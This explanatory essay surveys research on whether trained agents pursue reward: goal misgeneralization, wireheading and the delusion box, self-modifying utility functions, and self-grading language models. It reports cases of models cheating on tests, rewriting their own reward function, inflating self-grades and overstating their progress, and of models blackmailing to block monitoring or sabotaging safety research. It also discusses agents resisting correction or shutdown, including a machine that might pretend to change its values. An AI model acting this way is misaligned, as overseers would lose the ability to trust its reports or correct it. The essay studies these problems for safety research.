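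In 2023 Turner added a note limiting the essay to model-free policy gradients, which train a policy without using a model of the world to plan. Critics answer that the most capable agents will plan. AlphaZero, for example, searches possible continuations of a game for moves it predicts will lead to a win, and it is rewarded for winning. Turner accepts that AIXI, a theoretical agent that chooses whatever actions it predicts will bring the most reward, would pursue reward above everything else, but he doubts that any real training process produces something like AIXI.

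Another reply is that model-free training can itself produce an agent that pursues reward. Suppose there are two levers, and only the left one gives a reward. A simple network with no inputs learns to pull the left lever. If the designers stop training it and then swap the levers, it keeps pulling the left one forever. A second network is trained with the same learning rule, but it receives a record of its recent rewards, and the levers often swap during training. It learns to change levers after a few pulls without a reward, and it still does so after training has ended. This network meets Turner's definition in a small way, because false entries in the record would keep it pulling a lever that no longer gave a reward.

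Proofs that an algorithm will find the policy with the highest return also depend on conditions. Value iteration, for instance, repeatedly passes value back from each state to the states that lead to it. If taking a drug on the other side of the world would bring an enormous reward, that value eventually reaches the agent's current state, and the agent sets off to take the drug. But this works only if the algorithm takes every state into account. Turner points out that a real agent would soon destroy itself if it tried every action at least once.

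The two sides agree on more than the essay's title suggests:

- Reward is not, by definition, what a trained agent wants.
- In a finite world that the agent explores completely, and with unlimited time, most algorithms produce behaviour that maximises reward. Byrnes also accepts this in the discussion of *Reward Function Design*, and adds that outside these conditions "all bets are off".
- An agent that chooses its plans by accurately predicting their reward does pursue reward.
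- If thoughts about reward already guide an agent's actions, further rewards can strengthen them.

How closely future agents will resemble these cases is still disputed. The last condition matters most for language models, which have read a great deal about reward before their reinforcement learning begins. Turner had not analysed this case in 2022, and he now thinks it makes models more likely to pursue reward directly than he had believed.

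### The person who refuses the drug

An agent that plans with learned values can also act against its reward function. The person in Byrnes's example avoids an addictive drug because their learned values count addiction as bad, even though their brain's innate reward function would score the drug highly. *Reward Function Design* describes people who go further and change what their brains will reward to match what they already value. An alcoholic may take disulfiram, which makes drinking unpleasant, and someone addicted to opioids may take naltrexone, which blocks the drugs' effects.

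Most of us would admire this. But for a designer who had written the reward function, it would mean that the agent had rejected the intended goal and then altered the reward to match its own. The example shows that learned values can override reward, but not which values an artificial agent will learn.

### The agent that ran past the coin

The standard demonstration uses CoinRun, a simple video game with computer-generated levels. The agent starts on the left, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward of 10 for reaching a coin and 0 for everything else. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. When the researchers moved the coin to a random place, the agents still avoided the obstacles competently but generally ignored the coin and ran to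 the end of the level.

The reward was exactly right, since the agent received it only for getting the coin. But during training, an agent with any of the goals in the table would have received it.

| Possible goal | Coin at the end | Coin elsewhere | End wall that the agent can pass through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Get the coin | runs right | goes to the coin | – |
| Reach the wall | runs right | runs to the wall | stops at the wall |
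| Move right | runs right | runs right | runs through the wall |
| What the agent did | runs right | usually runs right | ran through it in all 114 cases |

The test with the wall also showed that the agent's policy conflicted with the learned value function that had helped to train it. The value function gave its highest scores to positions beside the end wall, and whether a coin was visible made no clear difference. Yet the policy took the agent straight past the wall. So even a designer who could read the value function perfectly would have wrongly predicted where the agent would go. Langosco and colleagues add that a policy could go wrong in this way even if the value function were correct.

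Success rates alone can hide an agent's failure to learn the intended goal. *CoinRun* (2023) reports that an agent trained on 100,000 levels got the moved coin in 59.13% of test levels, while a baseline agent got it in 55.50%. An agent that ignores the coin can still run into it by accident, and the trained agent's lead of 3.63 percentage points may only mean that it was better at avoiding monsters and lava.

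More varied training helps, and sometimes a little variety can help a lot. Langosco and colleagues greatly improved the results by placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels. Rohin Shah and colleagues repeated the demonstration in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) and found that agents trained with the coin anywhere in the last fifth of the level could find it anywhere. But the variety needed differs from task to task. In a maze where the agent had to find a piece of cheese in the top right corner, Langosco and colleagues had to spread the cheese over quite a large region before the agent stopped relying on the cheese's location.

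Designers also have to know what to vary in training. In another maze, the agents learned to reach a yellow line, then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. They chose the gem 89% of the time. This was a failure if the designers cared about lines, but the agents had no way to learn from training whether colour or shape mattered. In a third game, agents were rewarded only for opening chests, which required keys, and keys were scarce during training. The agents learned to value the keys themselves. When Langosco's team made keys plentiful, the agents went out of their way to collect all of them before opening the last chest, although half the keys were useless.

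These were small networks that learned everything from the game. Their failures prove that a correct reward is not enough, but we can infer little from them about how often a much more knowledgeable agent would make such a mistake.

### Learning too much or too little from reward

In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* (2025), Byrnes explains why more training may not help an agent whose values go wrong because it has seen too little. He considers an agent with two learning processes. One updates its beliefs about the world, for instance that Kampala is the capital of Uganda. The other updates its desires, as when someone tries a new activity, enjoys it and wants to do it again. The longer the second process runs, the more closely the agent's desires match the reward function. If the reward function has errors, as every one proposed so far seems to, the agent will eventually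 learn to exploit them.

The designers could instead stop the second process at some point and let the agent go on learning facts. But then the agent's values would depend on the order of its experiences. Suppose the update rule for learning values has a starting value of 0 and a learning rate of 0.5, and an activity brings a reward of 1 on two occasions and 0 on a third, with no later rewards. If the 0 comes last, the activity's value rises to 0.5 and then 0.75 before falling to 0.375. If the 0 comes first, the value ends at 0.75. Further training would halve the difference at every update, but if value learning stops there, the agent permanently values the activity twice as much in one case as in the other.

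Byrnes considers this the smaller problem. The larger one is that the things people want an AI to value, such as human flourishing, are loose bundles of associations. A new technology may offer something that fits some of these associations and contradicts others. A person would think it over and keep checking how they feel about it. An agent whose desires no longer change has nothing comparable to check, and might form a preference almost at random or become indifferent.

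A reader of the post doubted this, arguing that models such as Claude can already reason in detail about unusual moral cases, using intuitions they must have acquired somewhere in training, and that people learn much of their own morality from culture. For most of history, for example, few people objected to slavery, even when they saw slaves suffer every day. Byrnes anticipates part of this objection in the essay, writing that internet text is full of science fiction and people's reactions to it, so these cases are less unfamiliar to a language model than they seem. Neither Byrnes nor the reader has evidence about cases that are truly new.

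Byrnes doubts that stopping an agent's learning early would give it the value its designers want. Early stopping is a standard remedy for overfitting because a model learns the real pattern in its data before it learns the noise, but the value designers want is not necessarily the simpler one. "Don't mislead people" is no simpler than "don't get caught misleading people", and Byrnes expects an agent to learn the second first, since people visibly react when they notice a deception. An agent that stopped learning then would keep the wrong value. He thinks designers would have to block some changes and allow others, depending on the situation, and suspects that human compassion works in a similar way.

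The agent may also resist changes to its values. Someone who has spent years working towards nuclear disarmament would refuse a drug that made him content with the world as it is, because he wants disarmament to succeed. An agent with goals for the distant future would have the same reason to protect them. Byrnes calls such resistance a very strong default. It is not a certainty, because people often welcome the changes in their values as they get older. Whether designers should be glad of an agent that resists depends on what it valued when it started to do so.

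### What language models learn from cheating

In November 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic published an experiment in which they trained language models by reinforcement learning on coding tasks where a model could earn the reward by cheating. The models learned to cheat. According to the summary in *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026), they also started to do other things that the tasks had never rewarded, such as reasoning about harmful goals, cooperating with malicious people and sabotaging research on AI safety. Researchers call this emergent misalignment, because narrow training leads to much broader misbehaviour.

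The most informative result came from changing the training instructions to describe the cheating as acceptable. The models still cheated, but the broader misbehaviour did not follow. The reward for cheating was the same under both sets of instructions, so the reward function alone cannot explain what the models learned. Jose and Stastny attribute the misbehaviour to a link the model has already formed between cheating and being misaligned. Permission seems to break this link, so a model can cheat without becoming worse in other ways.

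They reproduced the effect with a different model, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, and 103 programming problems with deliberately incorrect tests. The model could pass by ending the program before the tests ran or by writing the expected answers into the code. They then measured misalignment as an average of ten scores, including whether the model would use blackmail to stop a monitoring system from being installed and whether it would frame a colleague for breaking the law. Models that had learned to cheat without permission became clearly more misaligned, while those with permission scored about the same as models that had never learned to cheat.

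Jose and Stastny also tried to give the permission in advance. They trained the model on about 56,000 invented documents that presented reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find weaknesses. Afterwards, the model spoke favourably of reward hacking, defended it in debates and approved of its own cheating. But when it learned to cheat in reinforcement learning, it became more misaligned than the models trained without the documents, scoring 0.37 to 0.55 across runs compared with their 0.25 to 0.36. The model's stated beliefs therefore poorly predicted what it would learn from reward.

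Even direct permission is not fully reliable. When another team, Golechha and colleagues, repeated the experiment, they found no measurable benefit in the models they tested. In *Conditional misalignment* (2026), Dubiński, Betley and colleagues trained models on examples of bad behaviour, such as insecure computer code, and tried three remedies: mixing in good examples, adding good examples afterwards, and describing the bad behaviour as acceptable. All three made the models look well behaved in standard tests, but the misbehaviour could remain hidden until something reminded the model of its training.

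Small changes to the questions could lead to misaligned answers. After GPT-4o had trained on a mixture in which a fifth of the examples were insecure code, it almost never gave misaligned answers to ordinary questions, but 22.3% of its answers were misaligned when the instructions asked it to format them as Python code. After models had trained with permission to behave badly, an instruction that resembled the permission could bring out the bad behaviour, even if it meant the opposite. The effect was weaker when models trained on their own outputs or on examples that included reasoning, which is closer to how Anthropic uses permission. Dubiński and colleagues used imitation instead of reinforcement learning, so the size of the effect in commercial training is uncertain.

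### Teaching the reasons

Anthropic has also tried to shape a model's values more directly. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied Claude Sonnet 4 in fictional dilemmas where it could pursue a goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing a colleague. It did so 22% of the time. Training it on about 10,000 examples of an AI doing nothing wrong in similar situations reduced the rate only to 15%. When the examples also explained the AI's ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3%.

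Another kind of training used examples in which a user faced the dilemma and the AI gave thoughtful advice. About 3 million tokens (fragments of words) of this advice gave the same improvement as some 85 million tokens of dilemmas like those in the test. The model trained on advice also did better in a broader check for misaligned behaviour. The quality of the reasoning was crucial. Without a step in which Claude rewrote the answers to fit Anthropic's written principles for its character, the rate was 19%.

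Kutasov and colleagues suspect that the original misbehaviour arose because Sonnet 4's safety training consisted mostly of conversations. When the model had to act on its own, they think, it fell back on what it had learned from general text, including stories about dangerous AIs. The model behaved worse when the AI in the dilemma had a name other than Claude, which fits this explanation. In another experiment, training on invented stories about good AIs and documents about Claude's principles reduced the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%. The improvement lasted through later reinforcement learning that rewarded harmless behaviour.

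This is good evidence that a model's values depend on more than its rewards, and that teaching it reasons can improve its behaviour in new situations where examples of correct behaviour do not. But most of these experiments trained models by imitation, and the later rewards supported the same values. Kutasov and colleagues don't believe their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat in tasks that reward cheating. They also found that better behaviour in a test can be misleading. Training directly on dilemmas like those in the test lowered the rate of misbehaviour there, but did not reduce misalignment in separate automated checks. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had this kind of training, almost never used blackmail in the test, but it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations unlike those it had trained on.

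### Do trained models want the reward itself?

Evidence that a model cheats does not settle Turner's question. *Confusion around the term reward hacking* (2026) points out that "reward hacking" refers both to behaviour that training reinforced because the reward was faulty and to cheating on a task that somebody has set. A model that writes the expected answers into its code may have learned a narrow habit without ever representing reward.

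Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, found a way to separate the two. They wanted to know whether a model does what it believes its grader rewards, even when a user or developer wants something else. They made two copies of a model and trained them on invented documents with opposite messages. One copy learned that the grader prefers a certain programming style and the developer dislikes it, while the other learned the reverse. The measure is

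grader gap = (how often the first copy uses the style) − (how often the second copy uses it)

If the first copy uses the style 80% of the time and the second 30%, the gap is 50 percentage points, which means the model tends to follow the grader. If the model follows the developer, the gap is negative. Both copies trained on similar documents, so the documents' side effects should largely cancel out.

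A simpler method would be to read the model's reasoning, which can be revealing. In one evaluation, a user asked a late training version of a model for a random odd number, while a stray block of data indicated that a grader rewarded even ones. The model reasoned that it should give an even number and answered 4. But Højmark and colleagues warn that a model's stated reasons often don't match its behavior, and that a model can act on its beliefs about the grader without mentioning them.

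The team, from OpenAI and Apollo Research, therefore applied the two-copy comparison to successive versions of OpenAI's o3 from a training run that focused on capabilities and left out safety training. The gap tended to grow as reinforcement learning went on. When the documents set two other authorities against each other, such as the user and the developer, the gap stayed close to zero. In another test, a model had promised not to use a forbidden tool that it needed for its task. Whether the late version kept its promise depended heavily on whether it believed the grader rewarded honesty or finishing the task. The early version's behavior depended much less on this belief.

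This is the strongest evidence here that reinforcement learning can make a model care about what earns reward. It does not show that the model values reward for its own sake, because Højmark and colleagues deliberately count a model as reward-seeking whether it values the grader's approval in itself or seeks it to protect some other goal, for example by avoiding changes to its values. The result also does not contradict Turner's argument about agents that start without any idea of reward, because o3 had learned about graders from text.

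## What changes when the agent judges itself?

In the experiments on reward-seeking, someone other than the model did the grading, but a self-valuing agent has some control over its own grade. It may be able to tamper with its reward signal or rewrite its utility function (its built-in measure of how good each outcome is), or its designers may ask it to score its own work. A remedy for one of these problems may not fix the others.

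### The delusion box

In 1954 James Olds and Peter Milner implanted electrodes in rats' brains and let the rats switch on the current by pressing a bar. The rats preferred the bar to food. Wireheading is named after experiments like this.

In 2011, Ring and Orseau put the idea into mathematical form in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*. Everything their agent observes, including its reward, first passes through a "delusion box". With each action, the agent also chooses a program for the box to run. The initial program changes nothing, but the agent can replace it with one that sets every reward to 1, the maximum.

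They compared four idealised agents, all with unlimited computing power, that differ in what they count as good:

| Agent | What it counts as good | What it does with the box |
|---|---|---|
| Reward-seeking | the reward it observes | sets the observed reward to 1 |
| Goal-seeking | observations that show it has reached its goal, the sooner the better | produces those observations |
| Prediction-seeking | correct forecasts of its next observation | produces something easy to predict |
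| Knowledge-seeking | observations that rule out as many theories of the world as possible | mostly leaves it alone |

Suppose the reward-seeking agent thinks there is a probability P that the box exists, and expects an average reward of r̄ from honest work if it does. Using the box is worth at least P per step. Honest work is worth at most P × r̄ + (1 − P), even if it would earn the full reward of 1 in a world without a box. So the agent starts using the box, at the latest, when

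P > 1/(2 − r̄)

With r̄ = 0.5 the threshold is about 67%, and with r̄ = 0.9 it is about 91%. An agent that does its job well therefore has to be more certain, but it can become certain enough by exploring.

The goal-seeking agent needs much less evidence. Each step of delay halves the value of reaching its goal. If faking the right observations takes three steps and really reaching the goal takes ten, the agent uses the box once P exceeds 2³⁻¹⁰, which is less than 1%.

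The knowledge-seeking agent has no motive to fool itself with images it made up, because they can't teach it anything about the world. Ring and Orseau conclude that this agent may be the best suited to general intelligence. But it is "safe" only in the sense that it does what it was designed to do. Its design includes nothing about people, so it would value an experiment on a city's water supply for whatever it learned from the results.

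A wireheading agent may still be dangerous. The reward-seeking agent can alter its reward while leaving the rest of its observations intact, so it can still see and plan. Ring and Orseau also considered a world that can change or delete the agent's code. With the box on, the agent receives a reward of 1 at every step as long as it remains itself, so it can lose reward only if its code is changed or deleted. They argue that, in a simplified case, its best behaviour is the same as that of an agent whose only aim is to survive. Many of their arguments are not full proofs, which they acknowledge by calling their results "statements".

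### Cheating when it isn't the best plan

These agents use the box because it gives them the highest return. Designers might try a reward limited to a fixed amount, so that an agent never gains much by cheating. *Satisfied, Not Solving* (Metoyer, 2026) tested this in a small grid where an agent had to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal.

The agent had three needs: to see new things, to pick things up and to open doors. Each started at 0.5 and grew over time. The agent's drive, D, was the sum of their squares, which started at 0.75, and its extra reward at each step was the fall in D:

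r = D(before) − D(after)

As with the shaping rewards of Ng and colleagues, the intermediate terms cancel, leaving the drive at the start minus the drive at the end. No behaviour can therefore earn more than 0.75 this way. Reaching the goal earned up to 1 more.

Metoyer then gave some agents a button that set all their needs to zero. The first press, at the start, gave an immediate reward of 0.75. Later presses only restored the reward the agent had lost as its needs grew again. The best plan was to press once or twice and still go to the goal. Metoyer confirmed on 200 sampled layouts that solving the task always gave more reward than an agent could get without solving it.

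The agents solved the task in 2 of 80 runs with the button, compared with 71 of 80 without it. In a second task, they succeeded in 0 of 20 runs with the button and 20 of 20 without it. In one comparison, 11 of 20 agents succeeded with the task reward alone, but only 1 of 20 did when they also had the needs and the button. Agents succeeded in every run when each press carried a penalty of 0.1, but in only 3 of 20 when the penalty was 0.01.

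The agents with the button kept choosing almost at random, so they had failed to learn rather than come to prefer wireheading. A better learning algorithm might avoid the problem, but Metoyer used PPO, which is a standard one, so designers cannot rule out this kind of failure by showing that the best policy behaves well.

### Valuing the world instead of the view

Ten years after his plan to reward machines for human happiness, Hibbard (2011), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, proposed a way to make the delusion box unattractive. The agent first uses its observations and actions to infer a model of the world. It then calculates utility from the state of the world in that model:

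u(h) = Σ P(z | h, q) × u(h, z)

Here h is the history of observations and actions, q is the most probable model, and z is one way the hidden parts of the world may have developed. The sum runs over all z. Hibbard compares this with his concern for his dogs. He can't see them, but he is content because he believes they are resting in the kitchen. A fake picture of happy dogs would not make him content if he knew it was fake.

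His main example is a guessing game. Three switches flip in a regular pattern, with a 1% chance of a slip at each step. The agent sees two of the switches and gets a utility of 1 for correctly guessing the position of the third. It can also replace what it sees with anything it chooses.

The third switch always copies the previous position of one of the visible ones, so an agent that keeps watching can guess correctly every time. An agent that fakes its observations has to rely on the pattern, and its guesses get worse as the pattern's slips accumulate. After a hundred steps it would be wrong about a third of the time. The agent therefore has a reason not to fake its observations, but Hibbard points out that this reason depends on the world being unpredictable. If the pattern never slipped, an agent that had learned it could stop looking and still guess correctly.

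The harder problem is to say what the agent should value before anyone knows what its model will contain. In chess, designers can supply the whole model. If they know nothing about the environment, they can't define a utility function of this kind. The physical world lies between these extremes. Hibbard's example is a utility function that equals "1 when John Smith is healthy, and 0 otherwise". The designers might supply a name, an address and some photographs, and the agent has to find something in its model that matches these details and something that corresponds to health. It may find no match or several, and the best match may change as it learns more.

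The dispute over smiley faces therefore arises here too. An agent like this wouldn't settle for a false picture of John Smith, but it might settle for something real that fits his description and isn't him. It also needs an accurate model. Hibbard (2013) accepts this in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, but replies that a bad model would cause much simpler disasters before it caused wireheading, as when someone mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer.

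Even a perfect match with people's values doesn't stop the agent from changing those values. Hibbard (2015), in *Self-Modeling Agents and Reward Generator Corruption*, describes a dilemma. If the agent always uses people's latest values, it gains by making people easier to please. If it uses their values from one date, which its program periodically moves forward, it has a reason to disable the update.

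His answer is to use the values that people held just before each action, but to penalise actions that make them more generous judges. Let

δ = (rating by people after the action) − (rating by people before the action)

where both groups rate the same events. Suppose people would have rated the results of an action at 0.4, but after the action they rate the same results at 0.7. Then δ is 0.3, and the action gets a value of 0. In the strictest version, δ must not be positive at any later time, while milder versions consider its average or its trend.

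The strictest version would also penalise a machine that taught people to enjoy music. The agent learns from ratings of past actions, so it has to work out for itself which future actions would corrupt people. Hibbard finds it hard to imagine a proof that it would always succeed, and suggests estimating the probability of success instead.

### Three ways to judge a change of goals

An agent might change what it wants instead of deceiving itself about the world. In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) studied agents that choose, with each action, both a move in the world and the utility function they will have from the next step onwards.

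Let u be the agent's present utility function and u′ the one it chooses. Let π be its present policy and π′ the policy it will follow after the change. The history after the action is h′, and V is the value of everything that comes later, calculated in the same way. Everitt and colleagues define three agents by how they value an action:

- Hedonistic: E[u′(h′) + γV(h′)], where the agent judges each future step by the utility function it will have by then.
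- Ignorant: E[u(h′) + γV(h′; π)], where the agent judges the future by its present utility function and assumes that it will keep its present policy.
- Realistic: E[u(h′) + γV(h′; π′)], where the agent also judges by its present utility function, but takes into account that the change will alter what it does.

Their example is an agent that plays chess by typing its moves into a text interface. It discovers a bug that lets it type a command instead, which replaces its utility function with one that always returns 1. Suppose it averages 0.6 per step when it tries to win and 0.1 when it doesn't care, and γ is 0.9. If it leaves its utility function alone, all three agents expect 0.6/(1 − 0.9) = 6. They disagree about the value of typing the command along with the next move:

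| Agent | Value of typing the command | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 1 + 0.9 × 10 = 10 | types it |
| Ignorant | 0.6 + 0.9 × 6 = 6 | is indifferent |
| Realistic | 0.6 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.5 | does not type it |

The hedonistic agent counts every later step as perfect, because the utility function it will have by then rates them that way. The ignorant agent sees neither benefit nor harm in the change, so it might type the command by accident or damage its own circuits. Only the realistic agent predicts that its future self would play badly and counts this as a loss.

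A hedonistic agent would still type the command even if it correctly predicted its careless play, because it would judge that play by its new utility function. Everitt and colleagues prove that if a realistic agent starts with an optimal policy, every policy it later adopts will also choose optimal actions by its original utility function. At each step, the agent gives a lower value to any change that would make it do worse by that original function, so it doesn't make the change. It can still make harmless changes, such as speeding up its code, and designers don't have to penalise self-modification.

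### What a realistic agent protects

The same reasoning would lead a realistic agent to preserve a mistake in its utility function. Suppose the designers had accidentally rewarded capturing pieces instead of winning. The agent would expect a corrected version of itself to capture fewer pieces, so it would resist the correction. It might also stop itself from exploring, since exploration usually lowers expected utility in the short run. If its designers had planned to improve its utility function gradually, the agent might rewrite itself so that it no longer learned.

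The theorem also doesn't cover wireheading. It shows that the chess agent won't change its utility function, but the agent might still alter the chess program so that it reports a win after every move. An agent whose utility is simply the reward it observes can be realistic and still use the delusion box. Such an agent would also need something like Hibbard's remedy.

The proof also assumes that the rest of the world doesn't respond to what the agent's utility function is. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) explores cases where it does. In one, a machine cares only about paperclips, and its programmers are thinking of switching it off. A promise to consider their welfare would not convince them, because its future self would have no reason to keep it. So the machine actually changes its utility function to give the programmers' wishes the same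 weight as paperclips, because by its original standard, a future with fewer paperclips is better than being switched off.

This might help designers who can read an agent's utility function and have the power to stop it. But the machine in the story changes only because it would probably get caught if it pretended, so a more capable machine might pretend instead.

### Why survival is a poor first value

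If a capable agent will protect whatever values it starts with, those values matter a great deal. In *Cognitive Bias for Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, Potapov, Rodionov and colleagues (2012) ask what the starting values should be for a universal learner, one that can in principle learn any computable pattern. Survival seems a natural candidate, because an agent can't achieve much if it is dead. The direct way to reward survival is to assign one value to being alive and another to being dead.

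The problem shows up in the update rule for learning values. Suppose an agent gets a reward of 1 for every step it is alive, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. As long as it lives, every state it visits is followed by the same rewards, so every value approaches 10. The agent therefore learns the same value for the edge of a cliff as for a spot far from it. It gets different information only when it falls, and by then it can't use that information. Evolution can work with such a reward because it compares many individuals, most of which die, but a single agent without prior knowledge can't predict a state it has never been in.

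Potapov and colleagues describe pain and pleasure as heuristics that fill this gap. Pain suggests that death is getting closer, and pleasure that it is getting further away. Both can mislead, for instance when an animal has to endure pain to stay alive. Curiosity is another heuristic. An agent without it could eventually discover that gathering knowledge helps it survive, but only if it lived long enough. An agent with built-in curiosity starts gathering knowledge straight away.

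An agent given such drives maximises them instead of survival, and the same kind of problem arises in all reward design. Potapov and colleagues argue that nobody can specify survival or friendliness precisely enough before the agent has any understanding of the world. They conclude that a general agent needs either a strong built-in bias or a way to learn better values during its life.

An agent that improves its values has to change the standard by which it judges, but Everitt's realistic agent is safe because it has a reason to keep that standard fixed. One possible solution is to fix an underlying standard and let the agent learn what meets it, for example by treating reward as evidence about a hidden quantity. If the underlying standard can also change, something has to determine which changes are improvements, and an agent that decides this alone may choose whichever standard is easiest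 to satisfy.

### Language models that grade their own answers

The theoretical agents above had to discover a way to control their reward, but developers have sometimes given language models that control. In 2024 Weizhe Yuan and colleagues introduced self-rewarding language models. The model wrote several answers to the same request, then acted as a judge and scored each one. Training made the highest-scoring answer more likely and the lowest-scoring one less likely, and the improved model repeated the process. The method was attractive because the judge could improve along with the writer, whereas a separate preference model usually stays fixed.

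This design doesn't directly reward generous marking, because only the ranking of answers to the same request matters. A judge that added two points to every score would not affect the ranking. But a bias towards a certain kind of answer, such as longer ones, could still grow from round to round.

Using the score as the reward removes that protection. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (Africa and Ting, 2025) shows why inflating the score should bring more reward than honest work. If a model can always give itself a 1, and honest work brings at most some lower reward r, then each honest step brings at least 1 − r less reward than inflating the score. This holds regardless of the discount factor or how good the answer is.

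They then trained two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, on doing arithmetic, judging whether film reviews were positive, and summarizing news articles in one sentence. In one condition, the model's own grade was its reward. In another, the model also graded itself, but an external measure determined its reward. In a third, it didn't grade itself and got the external reward.

When Llama graded its own summaries, its reward rose to about 0.95, but its accuracy, measured by overlap with a reference summary, stayed at about 0.05. When it received external rewards and didn't grade itself, both were about 0.20. Inflation, the average grade minus the average accuracy, was about 0.92 for summaries but only about 0.20 for film reviews, where the right answer is clearer. Mistral gave itself inflated grades but still got 75% of the arithmetic right, so a model can learn a task while also learning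 to inflate its grades.

When grades had no effect on reward, inflation on summaries was still about 0.55, so more than half of the gap would have been there without any incentive. Africa and Ting attribute this part to ordinary overconfidence. They recommend separating grades from rewards, but warn that a more capable model might inflate its grades anyway if it inferred that they could influence whether people deploy it.

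Those models had permission to set their own reward. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) reviews a 2024 experiment by Denison and colleagues in which models did not have that permission. The researchers trained language models on a series of tasks that were increasingly easy to cheat on, and some models then rewrote their own reward function, which the training had never taught them to do. This happened in less than 1% of attempts in the test environments. Further training against cheating and training to be harmless did not eliminate it. According to the review, the training was artificial, so the figure doesn't measure how often a model would do this in normal use.

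### Confidence and agreement as stand-ins for truth

A model can also provide its own reward without giving a grade. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, compare methods that train on problems without known answers. Some reward confidence, for example by averaging the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each token it wrote:

r = (1/n) × Σ log P(token)

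If the model gives every token a probability of 0.9, the reward is about −0.11, and at 0.5 it is about −0.69. Other methods use a majority vote, in which the model answers the same problem many times and each answer earns 1 if it matches the most common one and 0 otherwise.

Both methods assume that an answer the model favours is probably correct. If the model solves a problem correctly 60% of the time, the majority answer is usually right, and training pushes the model's accuracy towards 100%. If it solves another problem correctly only 30% of the time and gives the same wrong answer the other 70%, training pushes the frequency of that wrong answer towards 100%, and the model's reward rises just as it did on the first problem.

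He and colleagues call this sharpening. Their analysis shows that these methods all strengthen what the model already tends to say, so the result depends on whether the model was initially more confident when it was right. In their experiments, performance rose at first and then fell under every method. The timing of the collapse depended mainly on the model's initial tendencies and little on engineering choices. However, training on small sets of problems could avoid a collapse even when the model's first preferences were all wrong, which makes the approach useful for adapting a model to a narrow task.

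They had more success with rewards that depend on something outside the model's preferences. Checking a solution is often easier than finding one, and when they used this difference to produce the reward, performance kept improving without the same collapse. They describe this evidence as preliminary.

### Agents that decide whether they have made progress

Self-assessment also arises in longer projects, where an agent may work for days in repeated cycles and somebody has to decide after each cycle whether to keep the latest change. Park and Choi (2026), in *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?*, let an agent try to improve a product for simulated users. The agent could not see or reach the program that measured their responses.

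The agent claimed an improvement in all 54 cycles, but in 56% of them the measured result stayed the same or got worse. When the agent decided what to keep based on its own judgment, it accepted every change, and later changes lost 19% of the best result it had reached.

A stronger judge didn't solve the problem. It read the full product, every change and its own earlier verdicts, but 44% of the changes it accepted made things worse, and it rejected 38% of the real improvements. On a different task, where anyone could verify success from the finished work, the same judge made no false acceptances, so it was good enough when it could see the evidence. On the original task, a judge with access to the user measurements did better. It helped almost as much when it told the agent only whether it had accepted a change as when it also gave the numbers (an average result of 110 compared with 113).

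Park and Choi call this a pilot, and it used one agent and few tasks. It involved no training, so the agent had not learned to overstate its progress to earn reward, but its optimism still made its verdict useless.

### Agents that revise their stated values

Potapov and colleagues argue that values have to improve during an agent's life, and one test of this is to let an agent edit its own values. In *Values Shape What Self-Improving Coding Agents Build*, Liang, Waldner and Miikkulainen (2026) gave coding agents short statements of values based on the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory of what people care about. An agent with "openness" values, for instance, should prefer a bold change to a safe adjustment, while one with "conservation" values should be more cautious. Each agent worked on a program for 15 sessions of up to half an hour, and the researchers repeated every condition ten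 times.

When the agents' values were fixed, their scores could differ widely. On one programming-contest task, every agent with openness values beat every agent with conservation values. When the agents could revise their values between sessions, the spread of scores shrank to about a third of its previous size. Agents that began with openness values did worse than before, and those that began with conservation values did better. Most of the revised value statements became specific to the task, and they tended to grow to several times their original length.

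Liang and colleagues conclude that people still need to design the values. Their results are more mixed, because revision helped the agents with the worst starting point. The experiment also covered only one task, the values were working habits written in an instruction file, and the agents' underlying network never changed. Still, the agents did not behave like Everitt's realistic agent, which would have refused to edit good values. They replaced general principles with advice about the job at hand, which gives little guidance once the job changes.

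## Can the agent treat reward as evidence about value?

An agent could improve its values without changing the standard it judges by if that standard were a quantity it couldn't observe directly. It would try to make that quantity large and use each reward as evidence of its size. The agent would then gain nothing by tampering with the reward, just as a doctor can't cure a fever by cooling the thermometer.

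Suppose an activity has a hidden value θ. Before trying it, the agent believes that θ follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The reward signal r is θ plus random noise, also with variance 1. After a reading, the agent's best estimate is

E[θ | r] = r × (variance of θ)/(variance of θ + variance of noise) = r/2

A reading of 2 raises the estimate from 0 to only 1, because half of a surprising reading is probably luck. Now suppose the agent can rig the sensor to show 100 whatever θ is. Since the agent knows this, a rigged reading gives it no evidence about θ, and the estimate stays at 0. The agent therefore gains nothing by rigging the sensor, whereas an agent that wanted high readings would rig it.

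Rigging can also leave the agent worse off. Suppose it must next choose between the activity and an alternative worth exactly 0. With an unrigged reading, it chooses the activity whenever the reading is positive and gains 0.28 on average. With a rigged reading, it has to choose without information and gains 0 on average.

This depends on the agent knowing how rigging the sensor changes its signal. If the agent treated the reading of 100 as accurate, it would expect its estimate to rise to 50 and would rig the sensor.

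### Value learners

Dewey (2011), in *Learning What to Value*, argued that an agent built to maximise reward has a goal that people don't share, so a very capable one would often work against them. Dewey's alternative is the value learner, which starts out unsure of its utility function. It chooses the action that maximises

Σ P(h | action) × Σ P(u | h) × u(h)

The first sum runs over the histories h that the action might lead to, and the second over candidate utility functions u. The designers supply P(u | h), the probability of each candidate after each history. They can do this without knowing the right utility function, but they must know what counts as evidence for it.

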